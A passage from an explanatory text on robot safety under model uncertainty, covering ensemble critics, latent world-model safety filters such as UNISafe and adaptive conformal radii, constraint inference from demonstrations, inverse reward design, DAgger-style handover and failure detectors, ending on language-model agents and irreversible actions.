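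Suppose each of five critics misses 40% of dangerous pushes, and one dissenting estimate is enough to stop the robot. If the critics' mistakes were independent, all five would miss the same dangerous push only $0.4^5$ of the time, or about 1%. Now suppose every critic misses 30% of dangerous pushes because none of the training data showed them. Each critic independently misses one in seven of the rest, so each still misses 40% overall. About 30% of dangerous pushes would then be missed by all five critics, and the same would be true of a hundred critics trained the same way.

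## World models that confidently predict the wrong outcome

Critics trained on the same recordings can share an error. The problem can also start earlier, when engineers train a safety filter on a world model's predicted outcomes. The filter then learns the model's mistakes, and an ensemble trained on the same recordings may not reveal them.

### Training a filter on imagined runs

A *latent safety filter* starts with three learned parts. An encoder compresses camera images into a list of numbers $z$, the latent state. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A classifier $\ell(z)$, trained on labelled recordings, outputs a positive number for a safe state and a negative one for a failure, such as a toppled block. Engineers then feed the dynamics model its own predictions, which produces imagined runs without moving the robot, and use those runs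 to train a value function $V$. Without the discount factor, the equation is

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(\hat z')\Big\},$$

where $\hat z'$ is the predicted next state. The value is the lowest safety margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible from $z$ onwards, so a negative value means that failure is unavoidable. The same training produces a fallback policy, which picks the action with the highest value. On the real robot, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action and hands control to the fallback policy if the value of the predicted state is too low.

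A robot can therefore knock over thousands of glasses in imagination without breaking any real ones. But taking the maximum over actions makes the value vulnerable to optimistic errors. Suppose a car is so close to an obstacle that all three of its steering options lead to a crash, so the true value of its state is −1. If the model wrongly predicts that one option ends on open ground, with a value of 1, the maximum assigns that value to the car's current state. The equation then passes the value back to earlier states, and the fallback policy learns to choose the mispredicted option, which leads to a crash.

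Seo and colleagues show this kind of error with a toy car. Entering a certain rectangle counted as a failure, but the training recordings never showed the car doing so. When an imagined run took the car into the rectangle, the model's next prediction placed it in a safe spot elsewhere. A filter trained on such runs can rate driving into the rectangle as safe.

Other world models make similar jumps. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes a game of Pong in which the ball teleports back into play after a point. In another example, the encoder and decoder replace the walls of an unfamiliar maze with those of a familiar one before the model has predicted anything. A model trained on tables with rims could similarly add a rim to a table that has none. World models may also predict outcomes that are safer than the real ones. In *ICAT*, Lai,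 Huang and colleagues (2026) tested video-generating models on hazards drawn from real incident reports and safety manuals, and the videos often understated or omitted danger cues and severe consequences.

### Counting uncertainty as failure

UNISafe, the system that Seo and colleagues built, adds the model's uncertainty $u$ to the latent state and treats very uncertain predictions as failures. It replaces $\ell(z)$ in the equation above with

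$$\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the uncertainty threshold, set by conformal prediction, and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. Once $u$ exceeds $\epsilon$, the second term is negative, and the state counts as a failure whatever the classifier's output. The fallback policy therefore learns to avoid unfamiliar situations as well as known dangers.

The uncertainty comes from an ensemble of $K$ networks. Each predicts the next latent state as a bell-shaped distribution $f_k$. The score is the uncertainty of the pooled prediction minus the average uncertainty of the separate ones:

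$$u = H_2\Big(\tfrac1K\sum_k f_k\Big)-\tfrac1K\sum_k H_2(f_k),\qquad H_2(f)=-\log\int f(z)^2\,dz .$$

Suppose two networks predict that a glass will stop at points 1 centimetre apart. If each prediction has a standard deviation of 0.1 centimetres, the two hardly overlap and the score is 0.69, the maximum for two networks. If each has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the score is 0.12, because the predictions overlap substantially. The variance of the two predicted points is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish missing knowledge from ordinary randomness.

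Seo and colleagues first tested the ensemble score on a car whose 1,000 training runs never entered the failure region. The filter recognised 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. A version that scored only the density of the predicted state recognised 56% of the unsafe states, because the predicted state looks familiar after a false jump. Scoring the density of the state and action together raised this to 87%. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3, the ensemble score recognised only 43% of the unsafe states.

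In a second test, the car had to avoid a round obstacle, and the training data included 50 random runs that could hit it. A filter without the uncertainty term classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting positions, UNISafe raised the share of safe runs from 63% to 82%. The car could also leave the mapped area, which was harmless but unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty there, but a robot in a café wouldn't know its true position.

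The next task was closer to clearing a table. A simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 random starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| With density | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
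| With plain variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe had half as many failures as the unfiltered arm and completed the most runs. The plain-variance arm had slightly fewer failures than UNISafe but left more than a quarter of its runs unfinished. UNISafe overrode five times as many actions as the filter without uncertainty, and a fifth of UNISafe's runs still failed.

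Seo and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that pulled blocks from a Jenga tower. They replayed 50 recorded runs in which the tower had collapsed, and it collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the filter that did not account for uncertainty. Changing the target block's colour did not push the uncertainty over the threshold, whereas an image-based novelty detector might have raised a false alarm.

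### Disagreement that fades as the error grows

UNISafe relies on the ensemble disagreeing where the model is wrong. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption over longer imagined runs in *Biased Dreams*. They trained world models of the same general type on four simulated control tasks, such as swinging up a pole and making a two-legged figure run, using five random seeds per task. For each model, they generated 50-step imagined runs from the ten starting states with the least ensemble disagreement and the ten with the most. They then carried out the same actions in the simulator and compared the predicted body positions with the true ones.

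The error grew in runs from both familiar and unfamiliar states. Disagreement between ensemble members stayed low throughout the runs from familiar states. In runs from unfamiliar states, it began high but quickly fell to the same low level. Berger and colleagues explain that these imagined runs drift back towards states like those in the training data, even when the real body would end up elsewhere. The ensemble members then receive familiar inputs and agree on the next step. Their agreement applies only to that step and doesn't show whether the run should have reached that state.

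The models also predicted too much reward, probably because the familiar regions came from behaviour that performed well. When an observation corrected the latent state at every step, the reward predictions were accurate. The evidence for the pull toward familiar regions is weaker because it comes from two-dimensional pictures of a few runs. Berger and colleagues call it an observation, not a definitive finding.

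UNISafe can still flag a run if disagreement later falls, because its value function keeps the lowest margin along the run, so a single step above the threshold marks it as a failure. For its arm tasks, UNISafe also trains on imagined runs of at most 30 steps. Familiar starts are the more serious problem, because disagreement never rose there while the error grew.

A similar failure occurred in a driving simulation. Kwon, Delavari and Nam, in *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, trained a simple classifier to tell from the latent state whether an obstacle was present. Its AUROC fell from 0.85 on states that included the latest observation to 0.71 after 15 imagined steps, so the obstacle was gradually disappearing from the model's predictions. Ensemble disagreement gave no warning, since its AUROC for detecting obstacles was 0.52, close to chance. The experiment used a single training seed,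 so the exact numbers may not replicate.

Models that predict physical quantities, such as joint angles and speeds, seem to behave better. In Berger and colleagues' example, such a model's predictions became unstable in unfamiliar conditions, and disagreement rose with the error. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, argue that disagreement is a good indicator of error in these models if the networks have enough capacity. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* relies on this. It trains a filter inside such a model to avoid failures and uncertain regions, then retrains the model as the robot safely collects more data. On a pole-balancing task and a walking task, failures during training fell by at least two orders of magnitude compared with established safe learning methods.

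A robot with only a camera can't use such a model directly, because it doesn't receive the positions and speeds as input. Berger and colleagues suspect that the problem in latent models comes from how the models represent states, and that better uncertainty estimates alone won't solve it.

### The slippery zone

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a toy car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's uncertainty score hardly changed when the car entered the zone and stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. A map of the score across the whole area showed no visible difference between the inside and outside of the zone. Every member of the world model's ensemble had learned from a car that moved at one speed, so they all predicted the same wrong position from the start.

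Another filter, ACoFi, also failed. It adjusts its threshold according to the gap between the value function's output and its training target. That gap stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because both numbers came from the same wrong model.

Cao and Bansal instead measure the model's error directly. At each step, the dynamics model predicts a latent state $\hat z_t$. The camera then takes a new image, from which the encoder computes a latent state $z_t$. The error is the distance between them:

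$$e_t=\lVert z_t-\hat z_t\rVert .$$

The filter uses recent errors to set a radius $q$ around the next prediction and searches for the lowest value within that radius:

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1})=\min_{\lVert z-\hat z_{t+1}\rVert\le q} V(z).$$

When predictions have been accurate, the radius is small and the filter hardly changes, but after poor predictions the radius grows and the filter assumes the worst outcome within it. The prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the slippery zone, and the fallback policy steered the car away in time.

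### How the radius adapts

Conformal prediction normally assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, which fails when the world changes in the middle of a run. *Adaptive conformal inference* avoids the assumption by correcting itself after each step. It sets the radius at the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of the errors so far, then updates

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

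where $\alpha$ is the target share of errors outside the radius, $\lambda$ is the step size, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error fell outside and 0 otherwise. Cao and Bansal use $\alpha=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.05$. The radius therefore starts from the 80th percentile of the recorded errors. An error outside it lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and moves the radius to the 84th percentile, while an error inside raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.01. Four errors inside balance one outside, so in the long run about 20% fall outside, however the world changes.

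Over $T$ steps, the share of errors outside the radius can differ from 20% by up to $17/T$, so the bound guarantees nothing for very short runs and allows up to 37% over 100 steps. Cao and Bansal also cap the radius, because a very large one would include latent states that correspond to nothing real, but the cap weakens the guarantee further. With the settings they used on a real arm, there is at least a 75% chance that no more than about 56% of errors fall outside the radius in a 10-second run at 15 steps a second. This assumes the run resembles the calibration runs, which may not hold once the filter starts to intervene. The guarantee also limits only the share of steps outside the radius, so the one step that matters can be among them.

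### Results on robot arms

The experiments are more encouraging than the guarantee. In simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. A filter that ignored model error intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover, while the adaptive filter intervened earlier. When Cao and Bansal rendered the adaptive filter's worst-case latent state as an image, it showed the vase falling.

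When the model had only its natural errors, the adaptive filter had the fewest failures of the methods compared, and a similar success rate. Cao and Bansal then made the model worse by changing the length of its time steps or delaying its observations. With these changes, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate, but the arm often stalled without finishing. The adaptive filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the other two filters.

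Cao and Bansal tested four filters on a real robot arm throwing a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 successful and 20 failed throws with each filter in each of three conditions, 480 runs in total. In familiar conditions, every filter rescued many of the throws that would have failed. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the adaptive filter still rescued many, while the other two rescued few. When observations were ten steps old (about two thirds of a second), the adaptive filter rescued twice as many as the next best method. Cao and Bansal suggest that old images still look normal, so the ensemble members still agree. UNISafe had an advantage in the replays because it could not get stuck as it had in the simulation.

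UNISafe and the adaptive filter deal with different gaps in the model's knowledge. UNISafe's first car test involved a danger that was absent from the training data. Cao and Bansal tested dangers that were in the data, such as a collision, a toppled vase and a tomato on the floor, but with predictions that had become unreliable. Their filter searches for the lowest value near the prediction, so it won't detect a deadly state that the value function wrongly rates as safe, even if the search reaches that state.

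### What the observed error can miss

An agent can observe a prediction error only after at least one step goes differently than predicted. In the slippery zone, several such steps occurred before the obstacle. If a car expects to move 10 centimetres per step and moves 15, the first step inside the zone reveals the problem, and a car that was 60 centimetres from the obstacle still has 45 centimetres in which to turn. At the rimless table, as with the transition detectors, the first error comes only when the glass reaches the edge.

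The adaptive radius makes this case worse. Suppose the robot pushes a glass 30 centimetres towards the edge at 3 centimetres per decision. If all ten predictions fall inside the radius, $\alpha_t$ rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and the radius shrinks from the 80th to the 70th percentile of errors that were already small. The filter uses the maximum radius for the first few steps, when it has little data, but is less cautious by the time the glass reaches the edge. Correct predictions on the tabletop are little evidence that the model will predict correctly at the edge.

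The comparison can also fail because the robot sees only the encoder's version of the true state. If the encoder maps a glass hanging over an edge onto a familiar image of a glass against a rim, the prediction and the observation agree, and the error stays near zero. In the models used here, the encoder receives the predicted state along with the image, which may bring the prediction and the encoded observation closer together. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* cites a result that an encoder trained to predict the next latent state can do so while discarding every unstable mode of the system. Unstable modes are motions that grow instead of dying out, such as the tipping of a glass.

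Measuring distance in latent space is another weak point. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) also plans for the worst case near a prediction, and compares several ways of defining "near". With straight-line distance, the filter wrongly flagged 79% of safe states in one car test. In another, with a different kind of disturbance, it missed 25% of unsafe states. Seo and Bajcsy replaced this distance with a measure of how far a transition departs from the model's predicted distribution, and excluded next states that looked unlike the training data. In the first test, false alarms fell to 4%, while the filter missed 5% of unsafe states. In the second, misses fell to 7%, while false alarms rose from 0.1% to 2%. On a real robot arm that slid a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, the failure rate fell from 44% to 13%.

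These tests did not use the adaptive radius, so they don't show how much the same problem affects Cao and Bansal's filter. Seo and Bajcsy state that the alternative, planning for the worst case, helps only if the real transition is in the set of outcomes considered. If a model is trained on rimmed tables, a glass falling past the edge may be so unlike the training data that the filter excludes it as implausible.

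Even a large prediction error doesn't reveal its cause. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2026) uses a world model's surprise to reject input from noisy or faulty sensors, which preserved driving performance in simulation. A robot that also used surprise to detect errors in its world model would have to decide whether a surprising image came from a faulty camera or exposed a faulty model. If it wrongly attributes the surprise to the camera, it discards the only evidence of the danger.

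### Preventing false predictions

Because detection can come too late, preventing these errors would be better. Hansen and Wang argue that they come mainly from gaps in the data rather than the model's design. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and measured three warning signs. The first is how much a predicted latent state changes when the model decodes it into an image and then encodes that image. The second is how much the prediction shifts over the steps that compute it. The third is how much predictions vary when the model starts from different random noise. Each sign had an absolute rank correlation of about 0.80 with prediction quality on 9,000 new sequences from the training tasks.

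That relationship is strong, but it concerns tasks the model had practised. The first sign was also high on ten unfamiliar tasks and fell sharply after the model trained on them, so it does respond to large changes. It may not respond to the toy car's jump, because the jump ends in an ordinary state that the model can decode and encode easily.

*MEND* (2026) describes a way to repair predictions as they occur by finding the suspicious patches of a predicted latent state and moving only those towards valid states. This may help with distorted objects, but a valid state can be the wrong prediction. If the model predicts a smeared glass at the edge of a rimless table, the nearest valid state might be an intact glass against a rim.

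Changing the training data addresses the cause. When Hansen and Wang sampled evenly across tasks instead of across video frames, tasks with long recordings no longer dominated, all three warning signs fell, and predictions improved. A better encoder can also help. On unfamiliar tasks, encoders trained on far larger image and video collections reproduced scenes much more accurately than Hansen and Wang's own encoder did before extra training.

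For larger gaps, Hansen and Wang used the first warning sign to choose new data. Their system generated many imagined runs, picked the one with the highest predicted error, and carried it out in the simulator. With 50 such runs per unfamiliar task, the average performance score rose from 0.28 to 0.33, compared with 0.36 when the new data came from experts. This rule selects the uncertain actions that a safety filter such as UNISafe avoids. That is harmless in a simulator, but at a real rimless table the robot would choose to push the glass because the model's prediction was unreliable, and the glass would break.

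## Demonstrations that never show the danger

Engineers can avoid breaking glasses by recording a competent waiter. But a good waiter never pushes a glass off a table, so the recordings contain neither the mistake nor the reason for avoiding it.

### What the recordings leave out

Suppose the waiter clears rimless tables and always keeps glasses at least 10 centimetres from the edge. The recordings then show no glass near the edge. They also show none in the far corner by the wall, because the waiter has no reason to put one there. A glass in the corner would be safe, but nothing in the recordings distinguishes the corner from the edge, since both are empty.

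The usual way to learn from such recordings is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to output the demonstrator's action in each state. Small errors then take the robot into states the waiter never visited. If the cloned policy makes an odd move at 1% of its steps, it has about a 40% chance of making at least one in 50 steps. Suppose one such move leaves the glass 8 centimetres from the edge. The policy still outputs an action, just as a critic outputs a number for any image of the right size, but no recording shows how to pull a glass back from that position, so the next move is more likely to be wrong too. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, call these problems data mismatch and compounding errors.

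Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, tested a cloned policy that pushes two blocks into boxes of matching colours. It succeeded in 89% of runs under familiar conditions and in 57% after they changed the size of the blocks and the position of the boxes. They ended a run early if a block fell off the table and missed its box, because the policy could not correct the mistake.

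### Forbidden or unknown

An agent can treat a state that no demonstrator visited as forbidden or as unknown.

The argument for treating undemonstrated actions as forbidden is that the waiter probably had a reason to avoid them. The robot doesn't need to know the reason, and a needless detour does far less harm than a broken glass. But this reading also rules out everything the waiter merely happened not to do. Taken literally, it even stops the robot from correcting its own errors, because once the glass is 8 centimetres from the edge, pulling it back is as unfamiliar as pushing it further.

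An action missing from the demonstrations can be treated as "unknown" rather than "forbidden" because recordings have gaps for many reasons besides danger. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) studies competent experts whose control interface limits them, so their demonstrations reach the goal inefficiently and never show the better route. A robot that treated that route as forbidden would be stuck with the inefficient one. But "unknown" doesn't settle what the robot should do. It can't test an irreversible action, so it has to ask, find other evidence or assume the worst. Assuming the worst leads to the same behaviour as "forbidden", except that a mentor's later answer can lift the restriction.

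If the waiter never goes somewhere in the recordings, how much the robot can infer depends on how likely the waiter was to go there if it was safe. Suppose the robot starts with a 10% suspicion that a place is dangerous, and that the waiter would never enter a dangerous place. Sliding glasses along the edge would save time, so the waiter would do it in half of all recordings if it were safe. Ten recordings in which the waiter never does so raise the suspicion to 99%. The waiter would use the far corner in only one recording in a hundred even if it were safe, so ten recordings without a visit raise the suspicion to just 11%. To make this calculation, the robot needs to know what the waiter was trying to achieve.

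### Inferring the rule behind the behaviour

Constraint inference uses this idea. It looks for behaviour that would have earned the demonstrator more reward, and concludes that a hidden rule must forbid it. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a common version, which repeats two steps. It first trains a policy $\hat\pi$ to earn as much reward as the current constraint allows. It then updates the constraint to

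$$\hat c=\arg\max_{c}\; J(\hat\pi,c)-J(\pi_E,c),$$

where $J(\pi,c)$ measures how much policy $\pi$ violates constraint $c$, and $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. The new constraint is therefore the one that best separates the states the learner visits from those the expert visits. If the learner slides glasses along the edge to save time and the waiter never does, the edge becomes forbidden. The far corner stays open because it saves no time.

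This only works if the engineers know the waiter's reward. If the waiter avoids the window tables because of the glare, and the reward doesn't include glare, the method will infer that those tables are dangerous.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that the inferred constraint covers not only the failure itself but also the states from which the expert could no longer avoid it. This is useful for irreversible actions because it marks the point of no return, but that point depends on the expert's abilities. A waiter with quick hands, for example, might catch a sliding glass that the robot could not.

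Methods also differ in how well they assume the demonstrator performs. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) uses demonstrations that small changes could hardly improve, and warns that existing methods may need many of them. Most methods assume that all demonstrators want the same thing. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, drop that assumption and infer the shared constraints together with each demonstrator's preferences.

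In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) learn a constraint from safe demonstrations, without the recordings of unsafe behaviour or rule-breaking exploration that some other methods use. They train a dynamics model on the demonstrations, make small random changes to the expert's actions, and use the model to predict the results. If a changed run has a higher predicted reward than the original, they train the constraint to forbid it. They prove that this is correct if the expert is optimal and the predictions are exact, because an optimal expert would have taken any better run that was allowed.

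The method can forbid pushing a glass off a table without predicting that the glass will fall. A model trained only on glasses on tables might wrongly predict that a glass pushed past the edge keeps sliding at the same height. If that prediction makes the run look faster than the waiter's, the method still forbids the run. Wrongly predicting that crossing the edge has no benefit is more harmful, because the method then learns nothing about crossing it.

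In four simulated mazes with hidden obstacles, robots that planned with the inferred constraint spent about 7.5% of their time inside forbidden areas, compared with 18% for the main earlier method, which also had recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour. On five harder control tasks, violations were 35% to 97% lower than with that method. A simulated four-legged robot still broke the constraint on about 15 of every 1,000 steps, which is too many if each violation does irreversible damage.

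A simpler test shows why the expert's skill matters. Zhang and colleagues inferred the position of a wall from a single recording. The wall was at −3, and they estimated −2.98 for one simulated robot and −2.05 for another. They link the larger error to demonstrations that fit the optimality conditions less well. That error was on the cautious side, since it ruled out safe ground.

### Inverse reward design

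A designer who writes a reward function can leave the same kind of gap as a waiter. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer tests the reward on maps of dirt and grass and never thinks of lava. The written reward gives lava an arbitrary value, so a robot that later meets lava may drive straight into it.

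Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and not as a definition of it. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour *in the setting they had in mind*. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote, $w$ a candidate for the weights they really want, and $\tilde\phi$ the average amount of each terrain that the robot crosses in the design setting when it follows $\tilde w$. Then

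$$P(\tilde w \mid w)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta\, w^{\mathsf T}\tilde\phi\big),$$

where $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at the job. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate $w$.

Suppose two candidate rewards both give −1 for each square of dirt and −3 for each square of grass. Candidate A also gives −1 for lava, as the designer wrote, while candidate B gives −100. The design maps contain no lava, so every route on them has the same value under A and B. The written reward is therefore not evidence for either candidate over the other, and if B had a probability of 1% beforehand, it still does.

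On a new map, the robot can take a short route through lava or a long one around it:

| Route | Value under A | Value under B | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 dirt, 2 lava | −6 | −204 | −8 | −204 |
| 10 dirt | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

A robot that follows the written reward crosses the lava, and so does one that maximises the average reward. A robot that compares worst cases goes around the lava without being told that it is dangerous, though it does have to be told that the design maps had no lava.

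In practice there are far too many candidates to list, so the planner draws a sample and guards against the worst reward in it. With 100 draws, there is a 37% chance that candidate B never appears, in which case the robot crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that taking the worst case separately at each step was more reliable than taking it once for the whole route. No single sampled reward then has to penalise every dangerous kind of terrain, because different rewards can penalise different kinds.

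In the harder test, the robot received 50 numbers for each square and no terrain labels. The designer had fitted a reward to examples of dirt, grass and target squares. The cautious planner still avoided lava, because rewards that penalised lava's unusual numbers fitted the design maps equally well. The planner did worse when the designer based the reward on a classifier that sorted every square into one of the three familiar types and sometimes labelled lava as the target.

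The method fails completely if the robot's features don't distinguish lava from dirt. The short route is then worth −6 under every candidate, so the robot has no worse case to guard against. A robot whose features describe a table's size and colour but not its rim would have the same problem.

It can also fail when lava looks different but no candidate reward gives it a low value. Suppose the robot measures the red, green and blue in each square, and every candidate is a weighted sum of the three. If dirt is yellow, the target is red and lava is orange, halfway between them, then every candidate gives lava the average of the values of dirt and the target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention colour-coded terrain as a case in which probably no candidate would come close to the true reward.

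The robot also needs an accurate description of the design setting. If engineers wrongly record that the design maps contained lava on the shortest route, the robot will infer that the missing penalty for lava was deliberate.

Even when everything works, the planner avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot would avoid a giant pot of gold just as it would avoid lava. They expect the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

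### Deciding when to hand over control

Imitation learning methods have long used a person during training. In DAgger, the partly trained policy, called the novice, acts while an expert supplies the correct actions, and these examples are added to the training data. The data then include states that the novice drifts into, but the novice can do damage while collecting this data.

Menda and colleagues therefore trained an ensemble of policies and used its spread to decide when the novice may act. *CubeDAgger* (2025) gives the rule as two conditions. The novice keeps control only if

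$$|a-\bar a|\le \Delta \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma\le\bar\sigma ,$$

where $a$ is the expert's action, $\bar a$ is the ensemble's average action, $\sigma$ is its spread, and $\Delta$ and $\bar\sigma$ are thresholds. Menda and colleagues report better safety and learning than other versions of DAgger on a pendulum and a simulated running robot.

The first condition provides much of the protection against confident errors. Suppose the waiter would stop and all five policies propose sliding the glass another 3 centimetres. The spread is zero, but the waiter takes over because 3 centimetres exceeds the $\Delta$ of 1 centimetre. After training, the robot works alone and has no expert action to compare with, so only the second condition remains. A spread of zero meets it, and the robot slides the glass. *HG-DAgger* (2018) describes the method as approximating risk with familiarity, and calls the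 choice of threshold an open problem.

*ThriftyDAgger* (2021) combines novelty with a separate estimate of risk. It first trains a policy to imitate the human's recordings, then runs that policy to collect more data. It uses a value function trained on both datasets to help decide, at every step, whether the robot or the human should be in control. The policy's runs can include failures that are missing from the human's recordings, but the robot has to cause those failures to record them.

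### Detectors that have only seen success

To avoid causing failures, some researchers train detectors on successful runs alone. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, present a system of this kind called FAIL-Detect, which works in three steps:

1. It trains a score on successful demonstrations. In the most reliable version, a network learns to turn familiar observations into ordinary random noise. Unfamiliar observations tend to come out as unusually large values, and the score is their squared size.
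2. It computes the score throughout a separate set of successful runs and sets a threshold for each moment, so that about 95% of such runs stay below it from start to finish.
3. It raises the alarm when a new run goes above the threshold.

Xu and colleagues compared several scores by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes passed. With the best score chosen for each test, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. An engineer who had to choose one score in advance would do somewhat worse. When real robots had to handle a crumpled towel or one of a new colour, thresholds set under familiar conditions sometimes flagged nearly every successful run as a failure.

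The alarms often matched visible events. In one simulated run the alarm went off as a nut slipped out of the gripper, and in another as two arms dropped a hammer. A robot can pick up a dropped nut or hammer, but an alarm that goes off as a glass falls is too late to save it. Xu and colleagues also noticed that the scores sometimes depended more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images, so a missing rim could easily leave them unchanged.

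Römer and colleagues built a successor, FIPER, that requires two warning signs at once before raising an alarm: a run of unfamiliar observations, and high entropy in the actions the policy proposes when run many times on the same image. Entropy works better than variance here because variance is also high when a robot could pass an obstacle on either side, even if the policy isn't uncertain about either route.

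They compared FIPER with their own implementation of FAIL-Detect's best score. The table gives the share of failures caught, then the share of successful runs wrongly flagged.

| Task | FAIL-Detect's score | FIPER |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 57% / 23% | 75% / 43% |
| Stacking blocks | 48% / 10% | 84% / 38% |
| Pushing a T-shaped object | 17% / 7% | 98% / 56% |
| Folding a rope (real robot) | 54% / 24% | 100% / 30% |
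| Pushing a chair (real robot) | 100% / 17% | 100% / 7% |
| Average | 55% / 16% | 92% / 35% |

FIPER missed 8% of failures on average, and FAIL-Detect's score missed 45%. But much of the difference comes from the thresholds. Römer and colleagues gave each method the type of threshold that suited it best, which for FIPER was a sensitive one without a guarantee on false alarms. With the same type of threshold as FAIL-Detect's score, FIPER missed 41% of failures and flagged 13% of successes, only slightly better than FAIL-Detect's score. The two perfect results on real robots each come from 20 runs, of which about half or fewer were failures.

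FIPER can also raise the alarm when either sign appears. With the sensitive threshold, this rule caught essentially every failure but also flagged 95% of successes. Römer and colleagues' guarantee covers only false alarms, as with other conformal thresholds set on familiar cases.

Some dangers also give no early sign. In the rope task, turning the rope about its own axis changed how it bent, but the first image did not show this. The rope sprang back only after the robot had put one end down.

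Newer detectors monitor vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) measures the Mahalanobis distance of the model's features from its training data and checks whether each new plan agrees with the unexecuted part of the previous one. It raises an alarm if the distance is too large or the plans disagree. On six real tasks with two models, the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.63 to 1.00.

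Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can miss failures in which both features and plans look normal, such as a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction. A steady push towards an edge that the model doesn't register would be such a failure. They suggest adding a second model that checks whether the task is progressing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor that does this, but it is meant to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them.

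### Training on failures after all

Detectors that learn from failed runs can give earlier warnings. *ActProbe* (2026) predicts failure from the robot's planned movements and raises the alarm before the failure becomes visible. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues train their detector on the part of each run just before a failure. At the same rate of false alarms, it catches as many as 30% more failures early than the best previous learned detector.

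Their method also sets limits on both misses and false alarms. On unfamiliar tasks, those limits held in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for other methods. Even in the best case, the limits failed in about one run in seven.

*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that failed runs can be expensive and unsafe to collect, and may not include the failures that occur under new conditions. Podolinsky and colleagues released 3,180 annotated recordings of robots handling objects that other engineers can build on. For a danger that those recordings don't include, such as a glass at a rimless edge, someone would still have to simulate the failure or produce it with real glasses.

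## What language models know about irreversible actions

A language model can warn that a glass will break if it falls off a table, even if no robot has ever recorded such a fall, because people have written about it many times. Language models also act as agents that run commands, send messages and make payments. These agents can generally identify which kinds of action are hard to undo. But whether a particular action is reversible often depends on a fact about the specific system, and that fact isn't in any training text.

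### General knowledge and local facts

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large collection of text. The collection includes manuals that warn about delete commands and forum posts by people who ran them without a backup. To predict such text well, the model has to learn what usually follows from deleting, sending, paying and breaking. It can apply this knowledge to combinations of commands and objects that never occurred in its training text. A safety critic trained on one robot's recordings has narrower knowledge.

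The survey *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) states the usual rule that file deletions, emails and payments can't be undone, whereas a filter can remove a harmful sentence. This is a good default, but a deleted file may be recoverable from a copy, and moving a file, which is normally harmless, can destroy another file of the same name.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three requirements for restoring a system exactly:

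1. A complete record of the earlier state exists, and the agent can access it.
2. The agent already has permission to write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

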